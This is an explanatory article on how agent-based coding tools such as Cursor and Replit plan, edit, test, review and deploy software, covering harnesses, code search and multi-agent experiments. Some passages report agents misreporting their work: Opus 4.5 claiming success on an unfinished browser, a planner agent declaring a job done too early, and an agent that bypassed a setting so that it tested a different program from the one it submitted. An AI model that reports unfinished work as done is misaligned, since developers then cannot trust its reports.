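# Agent-based software development tools such as Replit and Cursor: how they work from plan to deployment, and how they are overseen

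## What are agent-based development tools, and how do they differ from code completion?

Agent-based development tools use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to build software instead of only suggesting code. A user describes a change in ordinary words. The tool then finds the relevant code, edits it, runs it, reads any errors and tries again. Some tools also publish the result online. Replit and Cursor are two of the best known. Others include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site.

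Cursor changed both owner and name in 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the start-up behind Cursor, on 14 August for $60 billion in stock, according to the technology site tbreak. Cursor said the deal would give it the computing power to build stronger and cheaper models of its own. On 30 November SpaceX's AI unit renamed the product Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product keeps the agent software that made it popular, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that SpaceX's older terminal tool now runs on the same software. Nearly all the published evidence about the product uses the name Cursor.

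### The stages of making software

Suppose a yoga studio has a website where customers book classes, and the owner wants to add a button that lets them cancel. Somebody first has to decide what the button should do, including whether customers can cancel an hour before class and whether they get a refund to their card or credit for a later class. Engineers call these decisions requirements. Design comes next, and it includes choices customers won't notice, such as whether to delete a cancelled booking from the database or keep it and mark it as cancelled. Keeping it leaves a record for the accountant and makes a mistake easier to undo.

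Coding turns the design into instructions that a computer can run. The button needs a few lines for the web page, a function on the server that frees the place in the class, and a request to the payment company for the refund. This code goes in a repository, which stores the project's files and the history of their changes. Each recorded change is called a commit. A programmer usually works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can check before anyone merges it into the main code.

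Testing and review mostly happen around the pull request. Tests are small programs that run the code to check that it works. One might cancel a booking and check that the place is free again, while another might cancel the same booking twice to check that the customer gets only one refund. In review, a second person reads the change and looks for problems that the tests miss, such as a flaw that lets any customer cancel another customer's booking.

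Deployment is the release of the change to its users. Most teams automate the mechanics with a pipeline, a series of steps that build, test and release the software after each change. The pipeline may release first to staging, a copy of the system for testing with made-up customers, and then to production, the live system with real bookings and payments.

After that, somebody has to monitor the site for errors and unusual patterns. Here, monitoring might reveal that the server compares the class time with a clock in the wrong time zone and refuses cancellations it should allow. The fix is another code change and goes through the same stages.

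Code completion helps with only one of these stages, coding, while agents can now take part in all of them. This means an agent's errors can do more harm. A programmer can reject a bad completion on the screen, but a bad deployment can wipe out next week's classes.

### From completing lines to working alone

Code completion is a single exchange with a model. When a programmer starts typing a function called "cancelBooking", the editor sends the surrounding text to the model, which returns a likely continuation. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. The model cannot open another file or run the code it has written, so it cannot detect mistakes.

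An agent, by contrast, is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result, and continuing until the task ends. Because a model can only produce text, it depends on a harness, the software around it that supplies its instructions, tools, context and limits. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as a terminal command to run. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cursor's list of the tools in its harness, which edit code, search it by meaning or for exact strings, and run terminal commands.

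With those four tools, an agent can do much of the work on the cancellation button. It might search the repository for the code that creates bookings, edit three files, run the tests and find from the output that cancelling a booking twice triggers two refunds. It would then correct the function and run the tests again. The agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, and code completion has no such feedback.

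*The third era of AI software development*, a February 2026 essay by Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, gives the company's own account of how developers moved from code completion to agents. It divides the history into three eras. The first began with Tab completion, lasted nearly two years and mainly saved people from typing predictable code. In the second, developers direct an agent through prompts and replies, and stay involved at every step. In March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user. By the time of the essay it had two agent users for every Tab user, and Truell reports that most Cursor users never touched the Tab key. He attributes the shift to better models, which could hold more context, use more tools and carry out longer sequences of steps.

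A developer can run only a few supervised agents at once, because they need the developer's attention and use the memory and processor of the developer's own machine. Truell's third era is that of cloud agents, each of which works on a separate remote computer. A developer can give one a task and come back hours later. Nelle and Robbins announced this version of Cursor in February 2026, in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*. Its agents test their changes by using the software they have built, then return a pull request with videos, screenshots and logs. For the yoga studio, a short video could show the class gaining a free place after the agent cancels a booking.

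Truell's essay, published the day after that launch, is partly an advertisement. He forecast that cloud agents would do the vast majority of development work within a year, that is, by early 2027. He also acknowledged that unreliable tests and broken setups are an obstacle, because a developer can work around them, but with a large number of agents the same fault interrupts every run.

Cursor met that obstacle in its own code. Hogan and Saripalli's *How we set up our cloud agent environment* describes how the company's agents at first had trouble even starting its software, because this required build commands and scripts that employees had memorized. Written instructions helped only a little. The engineers made a larger gain by replacing the commands with one simple tool that starts every service and restarts the ones that fail. According to the engineers, only then did cloud agents begin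 to add real value over agents on a laptop. The move to the third era therefore took ordinary engineering work on the agents' environment as well as better models, and every company with an old and complicated codebase would have to do that work for itself.

In September 2026 Cursor introduced a feature that moves the developer further from the code. As Robbins and Lindh describe it in *Introducing Projects*, the user talks to a coordinator, an agent that plans the work but writes no code. It assigns parts of the work to subagents, which research, build and test in parallel. The coordinator can also start work without a prompt, on a schedule or when a message arrives in a chat channel, and after a release it can monitor the logs and deal with bug reports. Cursor's engineers have used the feature for migrations, which are large, repetitive changes such as replacing one styling system with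 another across hundreds of pull requests. They read each pull request closely at first and review less as the fixes prove reliable.

### Two designs: Cursor and Replit

Cursor's main product is a code editor, and it suits people who can read code. Users usually open an existing repository, and the agent presents its changes as edits on the screen or as a pull request. If the yoga studio employed a developer, they could ask Cursor for the cancellation button, read the changed lines, and merge them. The studio's usual pipeline would then release the new version.

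Replit is an app builder that makes a whole application from a description and hosts the result. According to the documentation Replit had online in early December 2026, users need no technical knowledge. The studio's owner would describe the booking site in everyday language. For a larger request, the agent first draws up an ordered list of tasks, which the owner can revise or approve. It then writes the code, configures the database, sets up the servers and tests the result, and the owner publishes the site when it looks right. The agent has three modes, Free, Power and Max, which differ in price and model strength. As it works, it saves versions of the project, called checkpoints, that the owner can restore if something goes wrong.

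People check the agent's work at different points in the two designs. A Cursor user can read the changed code, and there are often colleagues and a separate pipeline between the agent and production, whereas a Replit user mainly has a working app to try out. The studio's owner can press the new button and see the booking disappear, but would have to think like an attacker to discover that it can also cancel other people's bookings. Replit also handles everything from the first description to the live site, which is convenient but removes the points where another company's system or another person might have stopped a bad change.

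The two products have become more alike. Replit now has a task board and background tasks, and it merges finished changes into the main version of the project, much as a programming team merges pull requests. Cursor's coordinator can take on a complete app.

### How much of the work agents now do

Cursor's own engineers are among the heaviest users of cloud agents. According to Hogan and Saripalli, cloud agents accounted for roughly one in ten pull requests merged into Cursor's main repository in December 2025. Truell gave a figure of 35% for the company's merged pull requests in February 2026, and Cursor reported more than 40% in May. Hogan and Saripalli report that the share had passed half by the end of July.

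These percentages exclude pull requests that developers made with an agent on their own machines, so agents' share of all the company's code is probably higher. They also count a one-line correction the same as a new feature. Cursor is an unusual workplace too, because its staff build the tool, fix it when it fails, and have strong reasons to use it.

Figures on wider use come mostly from GitHub. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) draws on *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly survey of activity on its platform. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counted 110 million of these agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times the March number. Calculations from these figures suggest that the total number of pull requests grew about two and a half times over the same six months,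 and that those not begun by an agent rose from roughly 90 million to 160 million a month. Agents' drafts have therefore added to other work more than they have replaced it, although some of that other work may have come from agents that GitHub did not recognise.

Outsiders who count from public data get much lower shares. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) looks for marks that agents leave on public work, such as a signature on a commit or an account belonging to the tool. In its December edition, 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests carried such a mark. A month earlier, Amplifying had found 21% in a similar sample, and 30.1% among all October pull requests in 32 programming languages. The samples are small and cover short periods, so the drop from 21% to 17.8% may not mean people used agents less.

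Much of the gap between GitHub's and Amplifying's figures probably comes from private repositories, which hold a great deal of company code that outsiders cannot see. In late October Amplifying counted about 1.6 million pull requests a week with Claude Code's mark, or about a fifth of its sample. That implies some 35 million public pull requests a month from people and agents together, less than a third of the 110 million that GitHub attributes to agents alone.

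Amplifying also misses some of agents' work in public repositories, and rightly describes its counts as minimums. When a developer accepts an agent's edits inside Cursor's editor, the commit often carries only the developer's name. Codex leaves no mark when it runs from the command line. Some teams squash a pull request's commits into one when merging, which can erase the agent's signature. Replit hardly appears in such figures because its agent records checkpoints as commits (about nine million so far on public GitHub) and never opens a pull request.

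The weekly counts for individual tools need particular caution. Claude Code's marked pull requests rose about a hundredfold, from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million in late November 2026, which is too large a rise to be a measurement error. But over four weeks in the autumn, the count for GitHub's Copilot agent fell from 12,025 to 170, and the count for Jules, Google's agent, fell from 23,134 to 9. A counting error seems more likely than a real decline, since two unrelated products lost nearly all their visible output in the same month and Copilot has 4.7 million paying users. Amplifying, however, treats the Copilot decline as real.

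Counting projects instead of pull requests shows how widely agents have spread, but not how much they do in each project, since a project counts whether an agent co-wrote a few commits or most of them. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub projects for traces of agents in files and commits, and calculated a low and a high estimate because some traces are ambiguous. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same group, put the share of projects with such traces at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025. By 21 February 2026 the estimate had reached 22 to 29%, across 128,018 projects.

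Unlike established projects, new ones have no old habits to slow their adoption of agents. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (June 2026) examined only newly created projects and found that agents were ubiquitous in its sample. Agents had built a large proportion of those projects almost entirely, and a significant amount of agent activity went undetected.

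## What parts make up such a tool, and how do they work together?

Cursor's documentation divides an agent into instructions, tools and a model. The harness brings them together each time the model runs. Suppose the yoga studio's developer opens the booking site in Cursor and types "add a cancellation button". The harness puts the request at the end of a much longer text, which starts with the system prompt, where the tool's maker sets out how the agent should work. Descriptions of the available tools follow, along with the project's rules, which the team writes down once so that nobody has to repeat them. One rule might be that the site stores all prices in cents.

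The model takes all of this as input and outputs either a tool call or ordinary text. The table shows what might happen next in an invented but typical run.

| Step | Tool call | Result that the model reads next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the repository for "createBooking" or "refund" | Seven matches in three files |
| 2 | Read `bookings.js` and `payments.js` | The text of both files |
| 3 | Ask the developer how late a customer may cancel | No answer yet, so the agent carries on |
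| 4 | Edit `bookings.js` to add a cancelling function | Edit applied; the developer answers "two hours before class" |
| 5 | Edit `bookings.js` to add the two-hour limit | Edit applied |
| 6 | Edit `my-classes.html` to add the button | Edit applied |
| 7 | Run the tests in the terminal | One failure: a booking paid in cash has no card payment to refund |
| 8 | Edit `bookings.js` to give cash customers a credit | Edit applied |
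| 9 | Run the tests again | All pass |
| 10 | Open the page in a browser, press the button, take a screenshot | The class has gone from the customer's list |
| 11 | None; the model writes a summary | The loop ends |

Before step 4, the model usually writes a short plan. For a small job, the plan is a few lines in the conversation, but for a larger one, many tools ask the developer to approve it first. The developer can also send a correction during the run, which Cursor delivers at the agent's next tool call to avoid interrupting an edit.

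The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, so the model decides when the job is done, and it can be wrong. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.5 kept stopping to report success on a web browser that was far from finished. Cursor sets no limit on the number of tool calls in a task. Users can also give the agent a lasting goal, such as fixing every unreliable test, and it keeps working until it judges that the goal is met.

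### Finding the right code

The studio's whole site might fit into the text that a model can read at once, but a large company's code won't, so an agent has to search it. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, reports in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that its agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for relevant code.

In step 1 the agent searches for exact text. Programmers have done this since 1973 with grep, a program that finds every line matching a word or pattern. Most harnesses use a faster successor called ripgrep, but both programs have to read every file. Marti reports in *Fast regex search* that a single search routinely takes more than 15 seconds in the largest repositories. So Cursor built its own search engine, Instant Grep, which uses an index.

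The classic index of this kind stores trigrams, which are overlapping runs of three characters. The word "refund" contains four: ref, efu, fun and und. The index lists the files that contain each trigram, and the engine picks out the files that appear on all four lists. It then reads only those files to check for the word itself, because a file may contain all four trigrams in different places without containing "refund". Marti prefers fragments of varying length with rare pairs of characters at their ends, since a search then needs fewer lookups and leaves fewer files to read.

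Exact search fails if the searcher doesn't know the right word. The studio's first programmer may have called the relevant function `releaseSlot`, with no mention of cancelling. Search by embeddings can still find the function. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated.

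*Semantic & agentic search*, a page of Cursor's earlier documentation, describes how Cursor used embeddings to search code. Cursor split the code into chunks such as functions, computed an embedding for each and stored the embeddings in a database. When the agent searched with a question in ordinary language, Cursor computed an embedding for the question and returned the chunks with the closest embeddings. The question "where do we handle authentication?" could lead to a file about sessions that didn't contain the word "authentication".

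Embeddings take a lot of computing, so Cursor needed an efficient way to find out which files had changed. It used a hash tree, or Merkle tree. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. Each folder gets a hash computed from the hashes of everything inside it, up to a single hash for the whole project. If the developer edits `bookings.js`, only the hashes of that file and of the folders above it change. Cursor's server compared its copy of the tree with the developer's from the top down, skipping every folder whose hash matched, until it reached the edited file. Without the tree, Cursor would have had to send the name and hash of every file at each update, which Stribling calculates in *Securely indexing large codebases* would come to about 3.2 megabytes for 50,000 files.

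The tree also let colleagues share an index. Copies of the same code within a company were 92% alike on average, so a new employee's computer could start from a teammate's index and search it straight away. The server returned a result only if the new computer could supply the matching hash, which it could compute only if it had the file. In the slowest 1% of repositories, sharing an index cut the wait before a first search from about four hours to 21 seconds.

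Cursor stopped using embeddings for code search in mid-2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that on 8 July the company removed semantic search (search by meaning) from the documentation's list of agent abilities. In the Cursor forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Alphayellowcat called the old index one of Cursor's most important technical advantages. Staff replied that models had become so good with exact search that semantic search no longer helped meaningfully. An agent that doesn't know the right word now tries several at once, such as "cancel", "refund" and "release", then lists folders and reads files to narrow the search.

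Cursor published no figures to support the change, and its earlier figures had favoured embeddings. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain found that agents answered questions about code 12.5% more accurately on average when they had both kinds of search. The effect on finished work was much smaller. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Cursor's rival GitHub also reports a small effect in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026), where adding search by meaning cut the time per task by 2% and left quality unchanged. Most users have therefore probably lost little. The forum's critics have a better case for large projects with inconsistent names, because each wrong guess adds a step to the agent's work and Cursor's own data had shown the most benefit in large projects.

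The new arrangement keeps the search index on the user's machine, where it takes up about half as much space as the code. It also uses a kind of hash tree, because Instant Grep builds its index from a version recorded in Git, the standard program for recording a project's history, and Git stores every version as a hash tree. Instant Grep then adds later edits on top. According to a staff reply in another forum thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, asking the agent which kind of search it has doesn't help, because models often list their own tools incorrectly.

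### Changing files and acting on the world

To edit a file, the harness has to turn the model's text into an exact change. In Claude Code, the model supplies an old passage and a new one, and the harness replaces the first with the second. This goes wrong when the old passage occurs more than once. If `bookings.js` contains the line "return true" five times, the harness can't determine which one to replace, and changing all five could break the site. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, from the University of Washington, recommends rejecting the edit and prompting the model to quote more of the surrounding text until the passage is unique.

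OpenAI's Codex uses patches, which describe several changes together with the lines around them. Cursor took a third route in 2024, when models were slow and clumsy at large edits. A strong model planned the change, and a smaller model that Cursor had trained for the purpose rewrote the whole file at about 1,000 tokens a second. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write text.)

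Models are now trained on particular editing tools, which ties them to particular harnesses. Willison (2026) relays an observation that the newest Claude models did worse than older ones with the editing tool in Pi, another harness, probably because Anthropic trained them on the one in Claude Code. Companies that offer models from several makers therefore have to adapt their harnesses to each model. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, write that Cursor's engineers spend weeks fitting the harness to a new model before its release. According to ZenML's *Engineering and optimizing an agent harness for production AI coding assistants* (2026), Cursor's work on the harness reduced unexpected errors in tool calls tenfold. A model's test results therefore depend partly on the harness used.

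The terminal is the agent's most general tool because it accepts any command that a programmer could type. The agent can use it to install a library, start the website, run the tests or change a database. The harness returns whatever the command prints, including error messages. The agent uses the browser tool to check what printed output can't show. It can open a page, press buttons and take screenshots, and a model that reads images can then detect that the new button covers the name of the class.

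Many harnesses reach outside services, such as the studio's payment company, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Someone, often the service's operator, writes a small program called a server, which gives the harness a list of tools and describes what each one does and what inputs it needs. The harness adds this list to the text that the model reads. When the model calls one of the tools, the harness passes the call to the server and returns the result. Connecting five development tools to 20 services would take 100 separate connectors without a standard, but only 20 servers and five compatible harnesses with one. What the agent may do with a service depends largely on its credential. A key that can only read payments lets the agent look up a refund, while a key with full rights also lets it issue one.

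Checkpoints let the user return to an earlier state of the project. Before making a significant change, Cursor's agent saves the files it is about to modify, and the developer can later restore them by clicking on that point in the conversation. Cursor stores these copies on the user's machine, separately from the project's Git history, and recommends using them only to undo the agent's changes. Cursor's checkpoints cover only files, so if the agent has run a command that deletes a column from the bookings database, restoring a checkpoint brings back the old code but not the column. On some other platforms, checkpoints also include the data.

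### Memory and the limit on context

A model retains no information between steps, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, including every file it has read and every error message so far. The text therefore grows with each step. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which keeps the repetition affordable. But every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, and a long task can fill it.

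When the conversation nears the context limit, the harness has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which may lose a detail that matters later. Harnesses also keep bulky material out of the main conversation. For example, Cursor's documentation page *Search* describes a subagent called Explore, which runs many searches in its own context window, on a faster model, and reports only what it found.

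Anything the agent should remember between tasks has to go into files. People write rules for the agents, and agents can also keep their own notes. In one Cursor experiment, a large group of agents maintained a shared "Field Guide", and the harness showed its index page to every new agent. The agents could write anything in it, up to a line limit. Such notes save later agents from repeating the same discoveries, but a mistaken note would mislead all of them.

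### Why one tool uses several models

Models differ more in price than in ability. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, gives agents vaguely worded tasks from real Cursor sessions, most involving several files. In version 4.1, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7% at an average cost of $6.54 a task, and Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5% at $0.31. Both ran with the amount of reasoning set to "High". They took a similar number of steps, 56 and 61, so the 21-fold difference in cost probably comes mainly from the price per token.

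One way to save money is to let Haiku try every task first and send only its failures to Neon. How much this saves depends on whether Haiku's score of 37.5% is the share of tasks it got completely right. Cursor calls the figure a score, never a pass rate, and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, calls it a "correctness score", so it may include partial marks for partly correct work. The calculation here treats it as a pass rate, which favours Haiku, because with partial marks the share of tasks it got completely right could be lower than 37.5% but not higher.

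On that assumption Haiku fails 62.5% of the time. If someone or something detects every failure, the average cost is

$0.31 + 0.625 × $6.54 = $4.40,

which is $2.14, or about a third, less than Neon alone. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the tasks that defeat Haiku are likely to be harder than average and to cost Neon more. On the other hand, the pair might solve more than Neon alone, because Haiku may succeed at some tasks where Neon fails. The next table leaves that bonus out and supposes that Neon can solve everything Haiku can.

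| Share of Haiku's failures detected | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Haiku's failures accepted as finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $4.40 | 63.7% | none |
| 80% | $3.58 | 58.5% | 12.5% of tasks |
| Half | $2.35 | 50.6% | 31.3% of tasks |
| None | $0.31 | 37.5% | 62.5% of tasks |

Worse checking lowers the bill, because undetected failures never reach the expensive model. Judged by the bill alone, the best choice would be not to check at all. When half the failures go undetected, a team saves $419 per 100 tasks compared with using Neon alone, but solves 13 fewer. That saves $32 for each lost solution, enough to pay for about half an hour of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Finding and fixing a bug that has already reached customers can easily take longer.

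At the same hourly rate, a developer who spends just over two minutes checking each task uses up the full saving of $2.14, so the scheme makes sense mainly where an automatic test can detect bad work. A check that rejects everything would raise the cost to $6.85, more than using Neon from the start.

Another approach is to give different models different jobs within the same task, as Cursor does with its Explore subagent. A model trained for programming isn't necessarily the best at every job in a coding task. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that in Cursor's experiments, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for programming.

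### Coordinators and subagents

When different models do different jobs, something has to divide up the work. In Cursor Projects, a coordinator that writes no code does this for jobs that can last months. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, a July 2026 article by Lin, gives a reason for separating planning from coding. A single agent on a large job has to keep both the overall goal and the details of its current task in context, and over time it loses one or the other. The separation keeps coding details out of the planner's context and lets each worker use all of its context for one small piece. Lin suspects that this matters more than the speed gained from working in parallel.

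For the studio, a coordinator might take on a complete refund system. One subagent would study how the site handles payments, another would write the server code, and a third would build the page. Robbins and Lindh explain that a Project runs in the cloud but can start an agent on the developer's laptop if something needs testing there. All the agents share a set of files. If one works out how to run the payment tests, it writes down the method for the others to follow. The coordinator only hands out work, so it is always free to answer the developer.

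One engineer at Cursor uses a Project to keep the product's look consistent. The coordinator reads each new pull request, and when it finds the same mistake twice, it adds an automatic rule against it. As with the migrations, the engineer reviews less now than at first. Robbins and Lindh also report that new users of Projects merge 30% more pull requests, and that people who mainly work through Projects merge six times as many. These figures come from the company selling the feature. The heaviest users may already have been the most productive developers, or they may be splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

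Replit divided the work among several agents much earlier. In its first version, from September 2024, a manager agent oversaw the job, editor agents each handled a specific piece of code, and a verifier agent checked the result. Models of the time made more mistakes when they had many tools and a broad task, so Replit gave each agent as little to do as possible. The verifier often asked the user whether the app worked, which kept a person involved at nearly every stage.

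Replit's current agent tests the app on its own and can do much more than the early version before it needs an answer from the user. It divides a job mainly by task rather than by role, as the early design did, so one agent may write and test a whole feature. This saves users time, but they see the app less often while it is being built, and an early misunderstanding can spread through several features before anyone notices.

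### Very large groups of agents

Cursor has tested how far the division of work can go. Its best-known experiment is FastRender, a web browser that Lin began as a personal project in November 2025. Browsers are hard to build, but published standards describe in detail what they should do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right.

After a single agent failed at the task, Lin tried a group of agents with equal roles that shared a file showing who was working on what. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, but many held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks, since none was responsible for the whole project. In a later version, one agent had to plan, assign, review and merge everything, but it started doing the work itself and declared the job finished too early.

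The design that lasted is a tree of agents. A planner at the top is responsible for the whole goal and can hand parts of it to other planners, who can divide their parts further. Workers at the bottom each take one task, complete it in their own copy of the repository, and send back a report with their results and concerns. Lin says in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the system's peak (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The agents made nearly 30,000 commits and wrote more than a million lines of code.

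Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026 with a video, a link to the code and no instructions for running it. Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code didn't compile into a working program. The attempt stopped with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits the critic tried compiled cleanly either. Cursor's article gave the impression that the browser worked, though the company had never said so outright.

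Lin's design partly explains the errors. When he required every commit to be correct, one small mistake stopped the whole group, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. He therefore let agents commit broken code, expecting others to fix it soon, and says that the number of errors stayed small and steady. He acknowledges that such a system needs a final clean-up before release, which Cursor had not done when it published the browser.

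After Lin's team fixed the errors and added instructions, Willison built the browser on his own computer on 19 January (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page and his own site were readable and mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus sign floating near the search button. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, didn't work because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still working on it.

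Outsiders also disputed Cursor's description of the browser as built from scratch. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, nindalf, pointed out that it used existing libraries to read HTML and CSS, the languages that describe a page's content and style, although the company's chief executive had listed both among the parts built from scratch. The commenter also called the browser little more than Servo, an existing browser engine. Willison thought the odd display faults showed that it was not just a wrapper around someone else's engine. Both observations can be true, because the agents had borrowed important components and written a great deal around them. Lin, replying under the name wilsonzlin, agreed that some core parts should not have come from libraries and said he had begun removing them. His instructions had never told the agents which libraries they could use, and this was corrected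 in a later run with an explicit list.

At the end of January, Willison reported that one engineer working with one agent had built a solid basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. FastRender had at least 50 times as many lines. It was meant to do more, but the difference suggests that much of its code was unnecessary.

Cursor's later experiments support that suspicion. In July 2026 Lin had an improved group of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access, no copy of the original code and no knowledge of the tests used to grade them. Those tests contain millions of queries with known answers. Within four hours the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. Given more time, every version of the new system reached 100%.

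With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts, in which agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways. 1,173 agents had worked on its most disputed file. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. In January Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July he found that they handled them badly, tending to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. Now a neutral agent settles conflicts, planners record their decisions in shared documents, and several reviewers, each given different information, examine the work. With one pair of models, both systems passed every test, but the old one produced 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

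The choice of models greatly affected the cost. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the rebuild cost $1,339, while GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. Opus 4.8 on its own cost $5,153, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, which takes the figures from Cursor's chart. A stronger planner didn't always save money. With Fable 5 as planner, planning cost slightly less than with Opus, but the workers used several times as many tokens, and the total came to $2,234.

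SQLite is a favourable case for this method. Few companies have an 835-page description of what they want, or millions of test questions with known answers. The original code is public, so the models were very likely trained on it, even though Lin withheld it from the agents. The tests check only whether the database answers queries correctly, not whether it would keep its data through a power cut. Lin has published the code from one run, but writes that Cursor has done only an initial review of it.

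## How do agents test, review, deploy and monitor software?

Cursor could check its agents' version of SQLite against millions of queries with known answers. An ordinary project has only the tests its programmers or agents wrote, and these cover only the faults somebody thought of. So when the yoga studio's agent finishes the cancellation button, the change still has to be tested, reviewed and deployed, and the live site has to be monitored.

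### Four levels of testing

Software tests differ mainly in how much of the system they run. Teams usually run the narrow tests first, because they take seconds and point to the faulty line. They run the slower tests, which imitate a customer using the software, last.

| Test | How it works | Fault it could find | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static check | A program reads the code without running it | The code passes a customer's name where the function needs a booking number | The code sets the cancellation limit to 12 hours, not two |
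| Unit test | A small program runs one function with made-up inputs | The function accepts a cancellation one hour before class | The web page sends the wrong booking number |
| Interface test | A program sends the server the same request that the web page would send | The server lets one customer cancel another's booking | The name of the class covers the button |
| Browser test | A program or agent opens the page and presses the button | The name of the class covers the button | The button fails on phones, which the test didn't try |

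An agent can test, review, deploy and monitor software, and it often writes both the code and the tests. If it misreads "two hours before class" as two hours before the studio opens, it will make the same mistake in the function and its unit test, and the test will pass. A browser test by the same agent can repeat the mistake, but it produces screenshots that the studio's owner can check without reading code.

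### Agents that try out what they have built

Replit's agent tests an app mainly by writing code that operates a browser. For example, the code can find a cancellation button by its label, press it and read the text that appears. This is quicker and cheaper than having a model study an image before every click. When code isn't enough, for instance because the page draws a control as a picture, the agent uses a screenshot to work out where to click.

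Replit's agent decides when enough has changed to justify a test, according to *App Testing*, a page of the company's documentation. The owner can watch the agent's cursor move through the app as the agent enters made-up data where a form needs it. Afterwards the agent fixes the faults it found and writes a summary, and the owner can replay a video of the session. Testing adds to the bill and works only for web applications written entirely in JavaScript or made with Streamlit, a Python toolkit.

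Sometimes the agent gets stuck, most often at a login page, and asks the owner to take over the browser. If the owner doesn't respond within ten minutes, the agent skips that step, and the test ends if it can't continue without help. If the studio's customers log in with their Google accounts, an owner who has gone to teach a class could easily return to a finished app with an untested cancellation button.

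Cursor's cloud agents test software on a remote computer with a full desktop. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, an agent starts the software and clicks through it in a browser. The agents send recordings with their pull requests, and a reviewer can also take control of an agent's desktop to try the software without installing anything.

Nelle and Robbins report that one agent at Cursor spent 45 minutes testing the menus, search and other features of the company's documentation site. Another added links to a page that a setting still hid from users. It bypassed the setting for its test and restored it before submitting the code. That was a sensible way to test the links, but the agent tested a slightly different program from the one it submitted.

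John Gilhuly, who directs part of Cursor's field engineering, has called one such recording a turning point in the company's use of agents, because a reviewer could see what the change did before reading its code. But *Inside Cursor’s agent factory*, Arize's account of Gilhuly's talk, points out that a video covers only the path the agent took.

Recordings can also leak information. Teams can choose to show them in the description of a GitHub pull request, but GitHub displays images only from public addresses, so anyone who obtains the long, unguessable link can open the recording without logging in. The agent should therefore test with made-up customer data.

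### Review before the merge

When the agent opens its pull request, the team's pipeline builds the site and runs the tests again on a clean machine. If a test fails there, a Cursor cloud agent tries to fix its own work, up to ten times per pull request. It does not attempt a fix if a person has added a commit or sent it a new message, or if the test was already failing before its change. A developer can turn off these fixes with a comment.

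Cursor's reviewing agent, Bugbot, then reads the changed code and comments on logic errors, slow code and security flaws. Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* explains that the first version, from July 2025, examined each change eight times, with the parts in a different order each time because the order influenced the model's reasoning. It discarded any bug that turned up only once, and a second model checked the rest for false alarms. That autumn Cursor replaced the fixed sequence with an agent that chooses what to investigate. The engineers had needed to keep the earlier version from reporting too much, but the new agent reported too little, so they told it to follow up every suspicious pattern.

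In June 2026 Cursor reported that the average Bugbot review took about 90 seconds, down from about five minutes, and cost about 22% less. Bugbot reported an average of 0.62 bugs per review, up from 0.56, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the reported bugs were real or how many bugs Bugbot missed.

Kaplan offers some evidence on false alarms. When a developer merges a pull request, a model judges which of the reported bugs the author has fixed. The share fixed rose from 52% in July 2025 to over 70% in January 2026. If 70% still held in June, reviews reported an average of about 0.43 bugs per pull request that the author fixed and 0.19 that the author didn't. Some of the unfixed bugs were probably real ones that the author put off. But a fix doesn't prove that a bug was real, especially if the author is an agent that changes whatever a reviewer flags.

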